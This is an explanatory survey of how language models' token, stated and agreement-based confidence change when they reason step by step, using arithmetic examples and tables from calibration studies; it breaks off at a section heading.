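GLM-Z1 corrected one error by checking its work. It first computed 4,312 × 2,784 as 11,004,608, then added the partial products in a different order and got 12,004,608. The mismatch led it to find the slip, and it settled on the second figure, which is correct. In another problem, the same model needed 4,924 × 3 and wrote 14,767 instead of 14,772. It had multiplied every digit correctly but combined the results incorrectly. When it checked again, it repeated the same procedure, got 14,767 a second time and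 accepted the answer as correct.

The first check worked because it used a different method, while the second repeated the original calculation, including its mistake. Suppose 60 of a model's 100 errors are random slips and the other 40 come from a faulty procedure that gives the same wrong result every time. Repeating the calculation could expose all 60 slips but none of the other 40 errors. The number of wrong answers would then fall from 100 to 40, and all 40 would have passed a check.

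## Why an answer looks more certain after a chain of steps

When a model writes its working first, it predicts the final answer from both the question and that working. The probability it gives the answer therefore depends partly on how well the answer fits the working. If the working contains a mistake, the model can give a probability close to 1 to the wrong answer that follows from it.

### One chain out of many

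A model that draws its tokens at random could write many different chains of thought for the same question. Let q be the question, r a chain and a an answer. The probability that the model ends with answer a is a sum over all the chains it could write:

$$P(a \mid q) = \sum_{r} P(r \mid q)\,P(a \mid q, r)$$

Each term in the sum multiplies the probability of writing chain r by the probability of giving answer a after it. *Latent Veracity Inference for Identifying Errors in Stepwise Reasoning* (2025) uses this formula and notes that the sum differs from the probability that the same model gives the answer when it replies directly. *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) points out that an answer can have a high total even if every chain leading to it is rare, because many chains can support it.

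In an ordinary reply, the model writes only one chain of steps, r. The token confidence of the final answer a to question q is then P(a | q, r). This probability is conditional on r, so it does not include any doubt about r itself.

Suppose a model multiplies 47 by 36 and writes these three lines:

$$\begin{aligned} 47 \times 30 &= 1410 \\ 47 \times 6 &= 272 \\ 1410 + 272 &= 1682 \end{aligned}$$

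The second line should be 282. Since 6 × 7 = 42, the model should write 2 and carry 4, and 6 × 4 + 4 makes 28. Carrying 3 instead gives 27. The addition in the last line is correct, but it uses the wrong number, so the model answers 1,682 instead of 1,692. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) lists missed carries and single digits off by one or two among the typical errors found by reading through two small models' four-digit multiplications.

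The probabilities in this example are invented. At the middle digit of the second line, the model gives 7 a probability of 0.55 and 8 a probability of 0.45. Everything else in the working is certain, and the final answer matches the working 99% of the time.

| The model writes | Probability of this chain | Final answer | Token confidence in that answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47 × 6 = 272 | 0.55 | 1,682 | 99% |
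| 47 × 6 = 282 | 0.45 | 1,692 | 99% |

The total probability is about 0.55 × 0.99 = 0.54 for 1,682 and about 0.45 for 1,692. The model is nearly as likely to give one answer as the other, but whichever chain it writes, it then gives that chain's answer 99% probability.

On average this effect can only raise confidence. For each chain, take the probability of the answer that is most likely after it. The average of these values over all chains is at least as high as the total probability of the most likely answer:

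$$\sum_{r} P(r \mid q)\,\max_a P(a \mid q, r) \;\ge\; \max_a P(a \mid q)$$

A model's average confidence at the end of a chain equals its overall confidence across chains only if every chain favours the same answer. If different chains favour different answers, confidence at the end of a chain overstates, on average, the model's overall confidence.

The sum measures the model's own uncertainty, which may be too low. A model that has wrongly learned that 47 × 6 is 272 will write it in nearly every chain, so the total probability of 1,682 will also be close to 1. Sampling many solutions estimates the sum, but it reveals the uncertainty that a single chain hides only if the model sometimes writes something else.

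### Nearly 100% confidence on word problems

The argument assumes that a finished chain usually leaves only one plausible answer, which the formula does not guarantee. Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, provide the evidence closest to arithmetic. They gave five open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters three sets of word problems and recorded the probability of every token. One set, GSM-Hard, uses GSM8K problems with larger numbers, so the arithmetic is harder but the stories are the same.

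The table shows three of the models. Its fourth column is the sum of accuracy and expected calibration error (ECE), which equals a model's average confidence if the model is overconfident at every confidence level.

| Model and test | Correct | ECE, answer tokens only | Implied average confidence | ECE, whole response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM8K | 82.4% | 0.166 | 99% | 0.053 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Hard | 35.0% | 0.622 | 97% | 0.457 |
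| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, GSM8K | 65.0% | 0.304 | 95% | 0.253 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-8B, GSM-Hard | 32.0% | 0.637 | 96% | 0.588 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning), GSM8K | 95.8% | 0.042 | 100% | 0.006 |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning), GSM-Hard | 81.0% | 0.190 | 100% | 0.144 |

With larger numbers, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell by 47 percentage points, while its implied confidence in the final answer fell by only about two points. Qwen3-8B got 19% of the GSM-Hard problems wrong, yet its implied confidence was close to 100% for every answer. Faulty problems inherited from GSM8K may explain a few of those errors, but not the whole 19%. Implied confidence is at least 95% in all 15 combinations of model and test, so the token confidence of the final answer is almost no help in deciding which answers to check.

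Ma and colleagues had the models reason in every test, so their data show that confidence is very high after a chain of steps but don't establish that the chain caused it. Testing that would require the same model to answer with and without a chain of steps.

### The same model with and without steps

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) made this comparison in *The Cost of Reasoning* with models that answer questions about images. One of their tests, MathVista, requires mathematical reasoning about charts and diagrams. They measured ECE and how well token confidence ranked the answers. The ranking score is 1 if every right answer ranks above every wrong one and 0 if the order is no better than random.

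| Model, on MathVista | Accuracy, direct → steps | ECE, direct → steps | Ranking score, direct → steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-4B | 34.7% → 41.9% | 0.397 → 0.513 | 0.32 → 0.20 |
| InternVL3-9B | 63.7% → 62.6% | 0.047 → 0.200 | 0.75 → 0.15 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 63.6% → 70.4% | 0.214 → 0.224 | 0.43 → 0.22 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 70.9% → 80.8% | 0.174 → 0.182 | 0.63 → 0.34 |

ECE rose for three models even though their accuracy also rose, which suggests that their confidence grew even faster. Across all four tests, ECE got worse in 13 of 16 comparisons. A reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B answered 80.3% of MathVista questions correctly, more than the ordinary version, but its ranking score was only 0.01, so its token confidence was useless for identifying its wrong answers.

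Welch and colleagues call the cause "implicit answer conditioning", meaning that the answer becomes predictable from the chain before the model writes it. To test this, they stopped Qwen3-VL-8B's chains at successive points and measured the probability of the answer it would eventually give. That probability rose at almost the same rate whether the chain ended in a right or wrong answer. Chain length does not explain the rise, because longer chains were associated with lower confidence.

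The researchers also edited finished chains. They replaced each appearance of the model's final answer in the working with a blank marker, then recalculated the probability of that answer. On a set of everyday questions about photographs, this raised the ranking score from 0.14 to 0.48, almost the 0.50 of direct answers. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. A difference in accuracy cannot explain these results, because the answers did not change.

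On MathVista, the same edit raised the score only from 0.12 to 0.20, about a fifth of the way back to the 0.52 for direct answers. This may be because a chain of arithmetic steps can determine the answer without stating it. In the multiplication example, deleting 1,682 from the working would still leave 1,410 and 272, which add up to 1,682.

Repeating an answer makes the effect stronger. Welch and colleagues had Qwen3-VL-8B reason through and answer 200 MathVista problems, then do so again with its earlier attempts still in its context. After one repetition, the probability it assigned to its answers was already close to 1. Reasoning models do something similar within a single reply. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) compared the answer each of five such models would have given at each step with its final answer. Between 41% and 52% of the models' reasoning tokens came after the two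 first matched, and much of that text rechecked or restated earlier work.

Michael and colleagues had the same problem in their study of eleven models. Before collecting data, they planned to score token confidence against the correct answers. But the models' reasoning sometimes named the chosen option before the final answer, and they judged that this biased the probabilities. They reported the comparison anyway for GPT-4o and two Llama models, and found that token confidence tended to be higher than the confidence the models stated.

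### Why confidence rises more on wrong answers

Text-only models show the same rise in confidence on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Seven models, including GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, gave their chosen option a higher probability after step-by-step reasoning than in a direct answer, and the increase was larger for wrong answers than for right ones. Reasoning also increased the proportion of wrong answers given with high confidence. Calibration generally got worse, although expected calibration error (ECE) over all questions fell for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which can happen through higher accuracy alone.

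Because confidence cannot exceed 100%, reasoning can raise it more on wrong answers than on right ones without favouring mistakes. Suppose a model's direct answers have an average confidence of 95% when right and 75% when wrong, and reasoning raises these to 99% and 97%. Confidence rises by 22 points on wrong answers but only 4 on right ones, which started closer to 100%. The gap that could have helped a user tell them apart shrinks from 20 points to 2.

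The MMLU result comes from multiple-choice questions, where the model only has to name a letter and most of the subjects involve no calculation. The image results come from tasks where a model may also misread the picture. Applying either to bare sums is an inference. The argument should still apply well to sums, because a line such as 1,410 + 272 leaves less room for a different conclusion than most reasoning in words.

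### Reading confidence earlier in the chain

The doubt in the 47 × 36 example did not vanish. It was visible at the digit 7, which had a probability of only 0.55. *PiCSAR* (2025) separates the two parts by taking the logarithm of the probability of the chain and answer together:

$$\log P(r, a \mid q) = \log P(r \mid q) + \log P(a \mid q, r)$$

The first term on the right is the confidence in the reasoning, and the second is the confidence in the answer. With the invented numbers, they are −0.60 and −0.01, so nearly all the doubt is in the reasoning. A program that saved the probability of every token would record this doubt. If the model wrote 272 as a single token, that token would have the low probability instead.

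Tokens can have low probabilities for reasons unrelated to arithmetic. A model may split probability between "So" and "Then", or between 47 × 6 and 6 × 47, and each such choice lowers the probability of the chain without making the answer less likely to be right. These reductions accumulate over a long chain, so researchers use only the probabilities of certain tokens or average over all of them.

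In the study mentioned earlier for its GSM8K scores, Wang and Zhang examined only the numbers the model computed, not those it copied from the problem. They converted the spread of probabilities at each number into a score between 0 and 1 and kept the lowest score in each solution. An even choice between two tokens scores 0.5, so the faulty digit in the example would score about that.

They applied this measure to two models that had received ordinary training on worked solutions and then on correct answers. In 24% of Llama-3.1-8B's wrong solutions and 12% of Qwen2.5-7B's, every number scored above 0.5. The shares for correct solutions were similar, at 20% for Llama and 13% for Qwen. Most solutions, right or wrong, therefore contained at least one doubtful number, so a doubtful number at this threshold did not indicate a mistake.

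Averaging token probabilities over the whole response seems to work better than using only the answer tokens. In Ma and colleagues' tests, it gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) in all 15 combinations of model and test. They also found that the average probability tended to rise during correct solutions and fall during incorrect ones, although no single token showed much difference.

Part of the improvement in ECE may come simply from lower confidence. An average that includes uncertainty about wording is lower than the confidence of the final answer, and lowering an overconfident model's confidence reduces its ECE even if the new scores separate right answers from wrong ones no better than before. Ma and colleagues' results support this explanation. They tried two kinds of average, one of which, the geometric mean, is never higher than the other. Switching Llama-3.1-8B to the geometric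 mean improved its ECE on GSM-Hard from 0.457 to 0.320 but worsened it on GSM8K from 0.053 to 0.117, probably because it pushed confidence below accuracy there.

The overall level of confidence does not affect AUROC. *REWIND* (2026) reports AUROC for 9,951 responses by Qwen2.5-Math-7B to the problems in MATH-500. Average uncertainty over the whole response separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.746, better than either the single most uncertain token or the largest jump in uncertainty. That is useful but far from reliable, because in about one in four pairs of a right and a wrong answer, the right answer has the higher uncertainty.

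Some of this signal may reflect chain length. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) examined a method that discards chains with low token confidence and concluded that it works in large part by favoring shorter chains, which are more often correct. Some models also lack the signal. When Llama 3.3 70B answered hard science questions in *Think Just Enough* (2025), its uncertainty fell similarly during right and wrong chains, with no statistically significant difference.

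### Doubt that appears partway through

*Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (Zhao, 2026) measured how well Qwen2.5-7B's token confidence at each step of its GSM8K solutions predicted whether the final answer would be right. In a sample of 300 problems, expected calibration error (ECE) rose from 0.186 at the first step to 0.312 at the eighth.

Average confidence hardly changed from step to step. Only long solutions have an eighth step, and these tend to belong to harder problems, so overconfidence more likely seems to grow because confidence didn't fall as the problems got harder. The exact figures are hard to trust because the model got only 63% of this sample right, compared with about 90% in a later run on the full test.

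Zhao also had the model finish the solution five times after each step, and recorded how much the five answers varied. In the sample of 300, variation fell slightly more over the course of wrong solutions than right ones, and the size of the fall did not predict whether the answer was correct. A model's answers can therefore become as consistent when they are wrong as when they are right.

The changes in variation on the way to that answer were more informative. On the full test, the model got 93% of problems right when variation never increased from one step to the next, and 82% when it increased at least once. Because most solutions with an increase were still correct, an increase is a reason to check an answer but does not show that it is wrong.

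### When the working exposes the mistake

A longer chain can also lower the model's confidence in a wrong answer or lead it to the right one. After reaching the incorrect 1,682, the model could check its result by another route, such as 50 × 36 = 1,800 and 1,800 − 3 × 36 = 1,692. The text would then contain two conflicting answers, and the model might split the probability between them or shift it to the correct one.

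But a check that repeats the faulty step, as GLM-Z1's did with 4,924 × 3, may give 272 again. The wrong number then appears twice, and the experiments on repeated answers suggest that confidence in 1,682 would rise. Training a model to notice its own mistakes is not easy either. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* describes a failed attempt to do this by inserting artificial errors into the training data.

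Some evidence suggests that networks react to earlier mistakes even when they don't correct them. In the multiplication tests described earlier, models gave the correct last digit a higher probability when Gambardella and colleagues supplied the correct earlier digits. The researchers concluded that the network distinguishes right digits from wrong ones in the text it is continuing. An early mistake might therefore affect the probabilities of later tokens. But the models in that experiment wrote no working, and a model that gives the correct digit a low probability may still give a wrong digit a high one.

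Models also sometimes give answers that don't follow from their own steps. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) had GPT-4 decode words whose letters had all been shifted along the alphabet by a fixed number of places. In such a task, a model may work out the letters S, T, A and Z but answer "STAY". With a shift of 13 places, when the letters GPT-4 worked out were wrong, it still gave the correct word 55% of the time if that word was likely, but only 19% of the time if it was unlikely.

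In these puzzles, a model can depart from a faulty chain of steps when a familiar word draws it to a different answer. In bare arithmetic, 1,692 is no more familiar than 1,682, so the final answer should follow the written steps more closely, even when they are wrong. No study has yet tested this directly by comparing token confidence on the same sums with and without written steps.

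## Whether stated confidence improves with reasoning

After a model writes out its steps, its token confidence in the final answer is usually close to 100%. Its stated confidence can be lower, because the model writes that figure after the chain and could report 60% if a multiplication three lines earlier was doubtful. Instruction-tuned models rarely make this adjustment. Asking them for steps makes more of their answers correct, but the confidence they state stays about as high as before. Reasoning models are usually better calibrated, most clearly on questions of fact, but they still state high confidence in many of their wrong answers.

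### How researchers ask for a confidence level

The simplest prompt asks for the answer and the confidence together. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked chatbots for their best guess and the probability, from 0.0 to 1.0, that it was correct. They also tried asking for only the answer first, then for the probability in a second message. In another version, the model chose from a list of phrases such as "Likely" and "Almost certain", which they converted into numbers using a survey of 123 people.

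Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, compared the direct request with four alternatives. One told the model to analyse the question step by step first. Another asked for a confidence level for each step and took the product as the overall confidence, so five steps at 95% give 0.95⁵, or 77%. A "top-K" prompt asked for several guesses, each with its own probability. In "self-probing", the researchers showed the model its answer in a separate chat session and asked how likely the answer was to be correct.

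Under any prompt, a model generates its stated confidence as text, so writing habits can shape the figure regardless of how likely the answer is to be wrong. Xiong and colleagues found that most stated values were multiples of five between 80% and 100%, and they suggest that models imitate the way people write about confidence. Describing the model as confident or cautious had little influence. ChatGPT's expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.274 when the prompt called it "a confident GPT" and 0.281 with "a cautious GPT".

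Token probabilities can also separate right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence does. When GPT-3 solved GSM8K word problems step by step, it got 52% right but stated almost 100% confidence throughout. The AUROC of its stated confidence was 0.50, no better than chance, while that of the probability of the tokens in the final number was 0.58. With the top-K prompt, which did not ask for steps, the AUROC was 0.54 for stated confidence and 0.69 for token probability.

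*Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (2024) tested for this mismatch on knowledge questions. A model that is equally likely to give two contradictory answers needs to hedge to express its uncertainty faithfully. The models in the study were poor at matching their wording to their uncertainty.

Stated confidence can be more accurate when it differs from the model's internal probability, because that probability may be too high. On TriviaQA, Tian and colleagues found an ECE of 0.068 for ChatGPT's stated confidence, against 0.140 for confidence measured as the share of ten sampled answers that agreed. Stated confidence can therefore be useful without reporting any internal probability, but only a comparison with correct answers can show whether it is.

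### Asking ordinary models for steps

Tian and colleagues tested ChatGPT on three sets of factual questions in 2023 and concluded that chain-of-thought prompting did not improve stated confidence. In the two-stage format, asking for an explanation before the answer lowered ECE slightly, from 0.131 to 0.110 on TriviaQA, from 0.340 to 0.323 on the science questions of SciQ, and from 0.431 to 0.419 on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. A plain request for an answer and a probability in one message gave lower ECE still, at 0.068, 0.234 and 0.389, so the format of the request mattered more than whether the model wrote out its reasoning.

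These questions mostly require recall, where steps add little, and Tian and colleagues left open whether their conclusions would hold for arithmetic. Xiong and colleagues tested arithmetic word problems, along with questions about dates, general reasoning, law and business ethics. The table gives their results for GPT-3.5 when it answered directly and when it wrote steps first. As before, the implied average confidence is the sum of accuracy and ECE.

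| GPT-3.5, direct → steps | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Implied average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 28% → 80% | 0.66 → 0.10 | 0.65 → 0.55 | 94% → 90% |
| Dates | 47% → 73% | 0.48 → 0.23 | 0.65 → 0.57 | 95% → 96% |
| StrategyQA | 66% → 68% | 0.26 → 0.22 | 0.53 → 0.60 | 92% → 90% |
| Law | 46% → 52% | 0.44 → 0.37 | 0.50 → 0.49 | 90% → 89% |
| Business ethics | 67% → 61% | 0.23 → 0.30 | 0.55 → 0.56 | 90% → 91% |

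On GSM8K, expected calibration error (ECE) fell to less than a sixth of its original value. Accuracy rose by 52 points, but implied confidence moved by only about 4. Across the five tasks, implied confidence stayed between 89% and 96%. The model stated roughly the same confidence whether it was right a quarter or four fifths of the time. In business ethics, where steps made the model less accurate, ECE rose.

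Writing out steps still greatly reduces the number of confident errors. Out of 1,000 GSM8K problems, GPT-3.5 would get 720 wrong when answering directly and about 200 when writing steps. Xiong and colleagues report that its stated confidence stayed between 80% and 100%, so nearly all of these errors count as confident at a threshold of 80%, and writing steps removed almost three quarters of them. The remaining errors were harder to identify from stated confidence, as AUROC fell from 0.65 to 0.55.

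GPT-4 is a more extreme case. With steps, it solved 93.6% of the GSM8K problems and stated 100% confidence in every answer. Its ECE therefore equaled its error rate, 0.064, down from 0.31 without steps. Writing steps removed most of its errors, but its AUROC fell from 0.81 to 0.5, so its stated confidence no longer helped identify the errors that remained.

The top-K prompt had the opposite effect. It left GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K at 23%, because the prompt did not ask for working, but ECE was only 0.196. Overall confidence and overall accuracy can never differ by more than the ECE:

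$$\bigl|\text{average confidence} - \text{accuracy}\bigr| \;\le\; \text{ECE}$$

Average confidence can differ from accuracy by at most the ECE, because overconfidence in one group of answers can cancel underconfidence in another in an average, whereas ECE ignores the signs and adds up the gaps. GPT-3.5's average confidence under the top-K prompt was therefore at most 42%, less than half of what it stated for a single direct answer. Having to list rival answers made the model much less confident overall, but not much better at telling which answers were wrong, with an AUROC of 0.585.

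Asking GPT-3.5 for a confidence level at each step lowered its accuracy on GSM8K from 80% to 76%, compared with ordinary step-by-step prompting. It also worsened calibration, raising ECE from 0.10 to 0.22. However, the stated confidence distinguished correct from incorrect answers better, with AUROC rising from 0.55 to 0.60.

The older models GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tend to state high confidence, and so do the small instruction-tuned models tested in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, which state near-maximum confidence for more than 90% of their answers.

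### Reasoning models and their ordinary counterparts

Reasoning models seem to have learned something more. Yoon and colleagues compared six of them with instruction-tuned models built from the same four base networks, each with about 32 billion parameters. Of the six sets of 1,000 questions they used, two were trivia and the other four were the mathematical and non-mathematical parts of two hard multiple-choice exams, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA. They told every model to reason about the question, then about its confidence in the answer, and finally to choose one of ten confidence bands.

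In 33 of 36 comparisons, covering six models and six question sets, the reasoning model was better calibrated than its counterpart on every measure in the main results. Those results leave out ECE for the two exams, and counting it would lower the total to 32. The main tables also give identical figures for QwQ and Qwen3 in its thinking mode on all six question sets, probably because of a copying error, so the number of independent comparisons may be nearer 30. In a separate run with different figures for Qwen3, the model was also better calibrated with thinking on. When it chose among phrases without numbers, its ECE on TriviaQA was 0.169 with thinking off and 0.079 with it on.

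The mathematical results are less clear than the overall count. The table shows three of the pairs.

| Ordinary → reasoning model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MMLU-Pro, mathematics** | | | |
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill | 66.9% → 78.5% | 0.094 → 0.105 | 0.81 → 0.84 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 80.2% → 86.1% | 0.067 → 0.072 | 0.79 → 0.78 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 59.8% → 80.9% | 0.156 → 0.036 | 0.68 → 0.78 |
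| **SuperGPQA, mathematics** | | | |
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill | 48.5% → 59.2% | 0.230 → 0.115 | 0.62 → 0.68 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 60.9% → 66.9% | 0.208 → 0.112 | 0.68 → 0.63 |
| EXAONE-3.5 → EXAONE-Deep | 34.3% → 57.1% | 0.336 → 0.205 | 0.59 → 0.65 |

The reasoning model was more accurate in every row, so its ECE could be lower even if its stated confidence were unchanged. On SuperGPQA, R1-Distill's accuracy was 10.7 points higher than Qwen2.5's and its ECE was 11.5 points lower. EXAONE-Deep's accuracy was 22.8 points higher, but its ECE was only 13.1 points lower. GLM-Z1's ECE fell by more than its accuracy rose, although its confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than GLM-4's did.

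Yoon and colleagues attribute the exceptions in AUROC to the multiple-choice format. When an ordinary model worked out a result that was not among the options, it tended to pick the closest option and state 85% confidence instead of its usual 95%. The missing result was in effect a clue that it had made a mistake. Ordinary models would not have this clue on a bare sum, so the gap between the two kinds of model could be wider there than on these exams. Yoon and colleagues did not test this, and the exam questions are far harder than school arithmetic.

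The best evidence that reasoning improves stated confidence, apart from its effect on accuracy, comes from trivia questions, where reasoning and non-reasoning models got similar numbers right. On one set, NonambigQA, the reasoning model GLM-Z1 was 7 points less accurate than the non-reasoning GLM-4 but had a lower expected calibration error (0.209 against 0.246) and a higher AUROC (0.72 against 0.64).

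### Which part of the reasoning helps

Yoon and colleagues then edited R1-Distill's chains and asked the model for its answer and confidence again. GPT-4.1 did most of the editing. In one version it removed phrases of doubt such as "I think" and "maybe". In another it cut every detour, including alternatives R1-Distill had considered and steps it had revised, and kept only the text that led to the final answer. The results on TriviaQA were as follows.

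| Chain that R1-Distill received | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 72.7% | 0.042 | 0.78 |
| Without phrases of doubt | 72.6% | 0.109 | 0.84 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 73.1% | 0.161 | 0.73 |
| No chain | 69.7% | 0.150 | 0.69 |

Accuracy barely changed between the first three rows, so it cannot explain the differences in calibration. Removing the detours made ECE almost four times as high as with the original chain and slightly higher than with no chain. Steps that lead directly to one conclusion seem to do little to lower the model's confidence. By contrast, removing the passage in which the model reflected on its own confidence raised ECE only from 0.042 to 0.063.

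The edit that removed the detours probably removed expressions of doubt as well. In the example that Yoon and colleagues print, a chain about a Danish order of chivalry shrinks from five paragraphs to a few sentences, and the phrases of doubt disappear along with the alternatives. Removing only those phrases raised ECE by 0.067, more than half of the 0.119 rise from removing the detours, so part of the effect may come from wording. But the two edits moved AUROC in opposite directions, which suggests that the alternatives also contained information about which answers were wrong.

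AUROC improved without the phrases of doubt because the model then stated either 95% or 65% confidence for nearly every answer. Its 95% answers were mostly right and its 65% answers mostly wrong, so its confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones well, even though both percentages were too high.

Ordinary models can copy this style of reasoning from examples. Yoon and colleagues put three of R1-Distill's reasoning chains on trivia questions into the prompts of three instruction-tuned models. On TriviaQA, GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029 and its AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.80, while its accuracy rose by less than 2 points. Qwen2.5's ECE fell from 0.135 to 0.091 and EXAONE-3.5's from 0.118 to 0.096. The starting figures come from a two-message prompt. With the single-message prompt used in the main experiment, GLM-4's ECE was already down to 0.084, so the examples did help, but by less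 than the drop from 0.150 suggests.

This result qualifies Tian and colleagues' conclusion, because their prompt asked ChatGPT for a one-sentence explanation, which is a straight chain. Yoon and colleagues cut chains short at ten points and asked the models for a confidence level each time. Reasoning models' Brier scores improved steadily as the chain went on. Ordinary models' scores showed no such trend, and on NonambigQA they were best before the first step.

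A worked solution to an arithmetic problem is also usually a straight chain of steps, such as 7 × 6 = 42, then a carry, then the next digit. If the trivia results hold for arithmetic, standard working would do little to improve stated confidence, and working that included a second method might do more. This is an inference, because all the experiments with edited chains and examples used trivia.

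### Reasoning for longer

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and o3-mini on five sets of questions and found them typically overconfident, often stating more than 85% confidence in wrong answers. The models looked well calibrated only where they were nearly always right. Across the five sets, Gemini's expected calibration error (ECE) rose almost exactly in step with its error rate, as would be expected if its stated confidence barely changed from set to set. Claude's ECE followed its error rate less closely.

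Telling these models to think step by step made little difference to accuracy or calibration, since they write steps anyway.

The paper's experiment on reasoning depth tested Claude and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning settings. On average, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration, although the abstract states that reasoning models become more overconfident with deeper reasoning. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, going from low to high raised accuracy by 10.8% and lowered ECE by 5.5%. The exception was SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions that researchers selected because GPT-4 had got them wrong. On these questions, extra reasoning hardly raised accuracy, and ECE rose by considerably more.

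Mei and colleagues also looked at the questions that a model got wrong at all three settings. Since accuracy on these is zero, ECE equals the average confidence the model stated. This average rose by about 7 percentage points for o3-mini between the low and high settings, and by about 2 for Claude. This supports the claim that more reasoning makes models surer of persistent mistakes, but the analysis leaves out every question that extra reasoning helped the model to solve, so it does not show that their confidence becomes a worse guide overall.

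Most of the apparent conflict with Yoon and colleagues comes from the comparisons each group made. Mei and colleagues tested no ordinary models, so they could not say whether reasoning models were better or worse than their counterparts. Yoon and colleagues also found plenty of overconfidence, since a model can be less overconfident than its predecessor but still badly overconfident. R1-Distill rarely chose a confidence band below 55%, and its ECE was 0.195 on NonambigQA, where it got about half the questions wrong.

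The prompts also differed. Mei and colleagues asked for a number from 0 to 100, whereas the main experiment of Yoon and colleagues offered ten bands, each with a phrase attached. When Yoon and colleagues asked for a bare probability in a side experiment, much of the reasoning models' advantage disappeared. R1-Distill's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.184, close to the 0.195 of the ordinary Qwen2.5. On NonambigQA, three of four reasoning models had a higher ECE than their non-reasoning counterparts, though two of them by less than 0.01. All four still had a higher AUROC. Reasoning seems to have improved the ranking of answers by confidence more reliably than the accuracy of the stated probabilities.

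The two groups come closest to disagreeing over long chains. Yoon and colleagues found that calibration improved as a chain unfolded, while on SimpleQA it got worse with a larger reasoning budget. However, the first result comes from cutting finished chains short, and the second from letting models reason for longer. When Yoon and colleagues forced models past their normal stopping point by adding the word "Wait,", calibration did not reliably improve. Extra reasoning may help while the model is still finding alternatives and stop helping once it only repeats earlier reasoning.

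Neither study tested elementary arithmetic. The closest material in Mei and colleagues' tests was a set of abstract algebra exam questions. Extra steps can correct a wrong answer in arithmetic, as they often did on GPQA, but they cannot supply a date that a model never learned. Overall calibration in arithmetic should therefore tend to improve with more steps. The remaining errors would be those that persist despite further reasoning, and Mei and colleagues found that confidence rose on errors of this kind.

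### The model's own answers

A model usually states its confidence in an answer it has just written. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested whether this affects the confidence it states. They gave six open models a question and an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The same answer appeared as the model's own reply in one version and as part of the user's message in the other.

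On the multiple-choice exam MMLU, the models were on average 18 percentage points more confident in answers presented as their own when they stated their confidence as a percentage, and 27 points more confident when they chose from phrases ranging from "very low" to "very high". GPT-5.2, the only commercial model in the study, showed gaps of 11 and 22 points. A tendency to agree with the user would have produced the opposite result.

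The experiment on MMLU has two weaknesses. The researchers placed each of the four options in the model's reply in turn, so most of the answers presented as the model's own were wrong, and it might never have given them. The wording of the final question, which asked whether the answer was correct, also changed from "your answer" to "the answer", and this could account for some of the effect.

On GSM8K, which has no answer options, the models judged a single answer to each problem. The average gap was 10 points with percentages and 14 with phrases, but it depended heavily on model size.

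| Extra confidence in "own" answers, GSM8K, phrases | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 (8B and 70B) | 29 points | 4 points |
| Qwen3 (4B and 30B) | 24 points | 1 point |
| Gemma 3 (4B and 27B) | 20 points | 3 points |

The larger models may have had less room for a gap because they solve most GSM8K problems. If they rate a correct answer near 100% when it comes from the user, they cannot rate it much higher when it is their own. On MMLU, where three-quarters of the answers were wrong, Qwen3-30B's gap was 46 points. A large model could therefore still favour its own wrong answers to sums, even if its average over mostly correct answers shows hardly any bias.

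Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues recommend pasting the model's answer into a user message before asking for a confidence level. When models stated their confidence as a percentage, this lowered ECE on GSM8K by 0.08 on average. The paper does not report AUROC, so the improvement may reflect only lower confidence in right and wrong answers alike. Its plots of the MMLU results show that models rated some wrong answers near 0% when the answers were presented as the user's and up to 60% when they were presented as the model's own, so the change would help a user spot at least those mistakes.

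Other attempts to separate the answer from its assessment have had mixed results. Xiong and colleagues found that self-probing, which uses a separate chat session, improved GPT-4 more consistently than their other prompts. Mei and colleagues also used a new session, but gave the model the whole chain of reasoning and told it to look for flaws. On average, this improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident. In one chemistry question that both o3-mini and Claude got wrong, o3-mini's confidence fell from 95% to 75% after it looked for flaws, while Claude's rose from 90% to 95%.

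A written multiplication should be easier to review than an argument about chemistry, because a second reader can recompute every line. But a model checking its own work may repeat its mistake, as GLM-Z1 did when it rechecked 4,924 × 3. Another approach is to train the model to report its confidence more accurately, which does not depend on how the user phrases the question.

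## Agreement between repeated solutions as a measure of confidence

Token confidence and stated confidence both come from a single solution, so a mistake early in the working may not lower either one. Agreement confidence compares many solutions to the same problem, which often contain different mistakes. On school-level problems, agreement confidence can be too low for models that reason step by step, while the other two measures are usually too high.

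### Counting the answers

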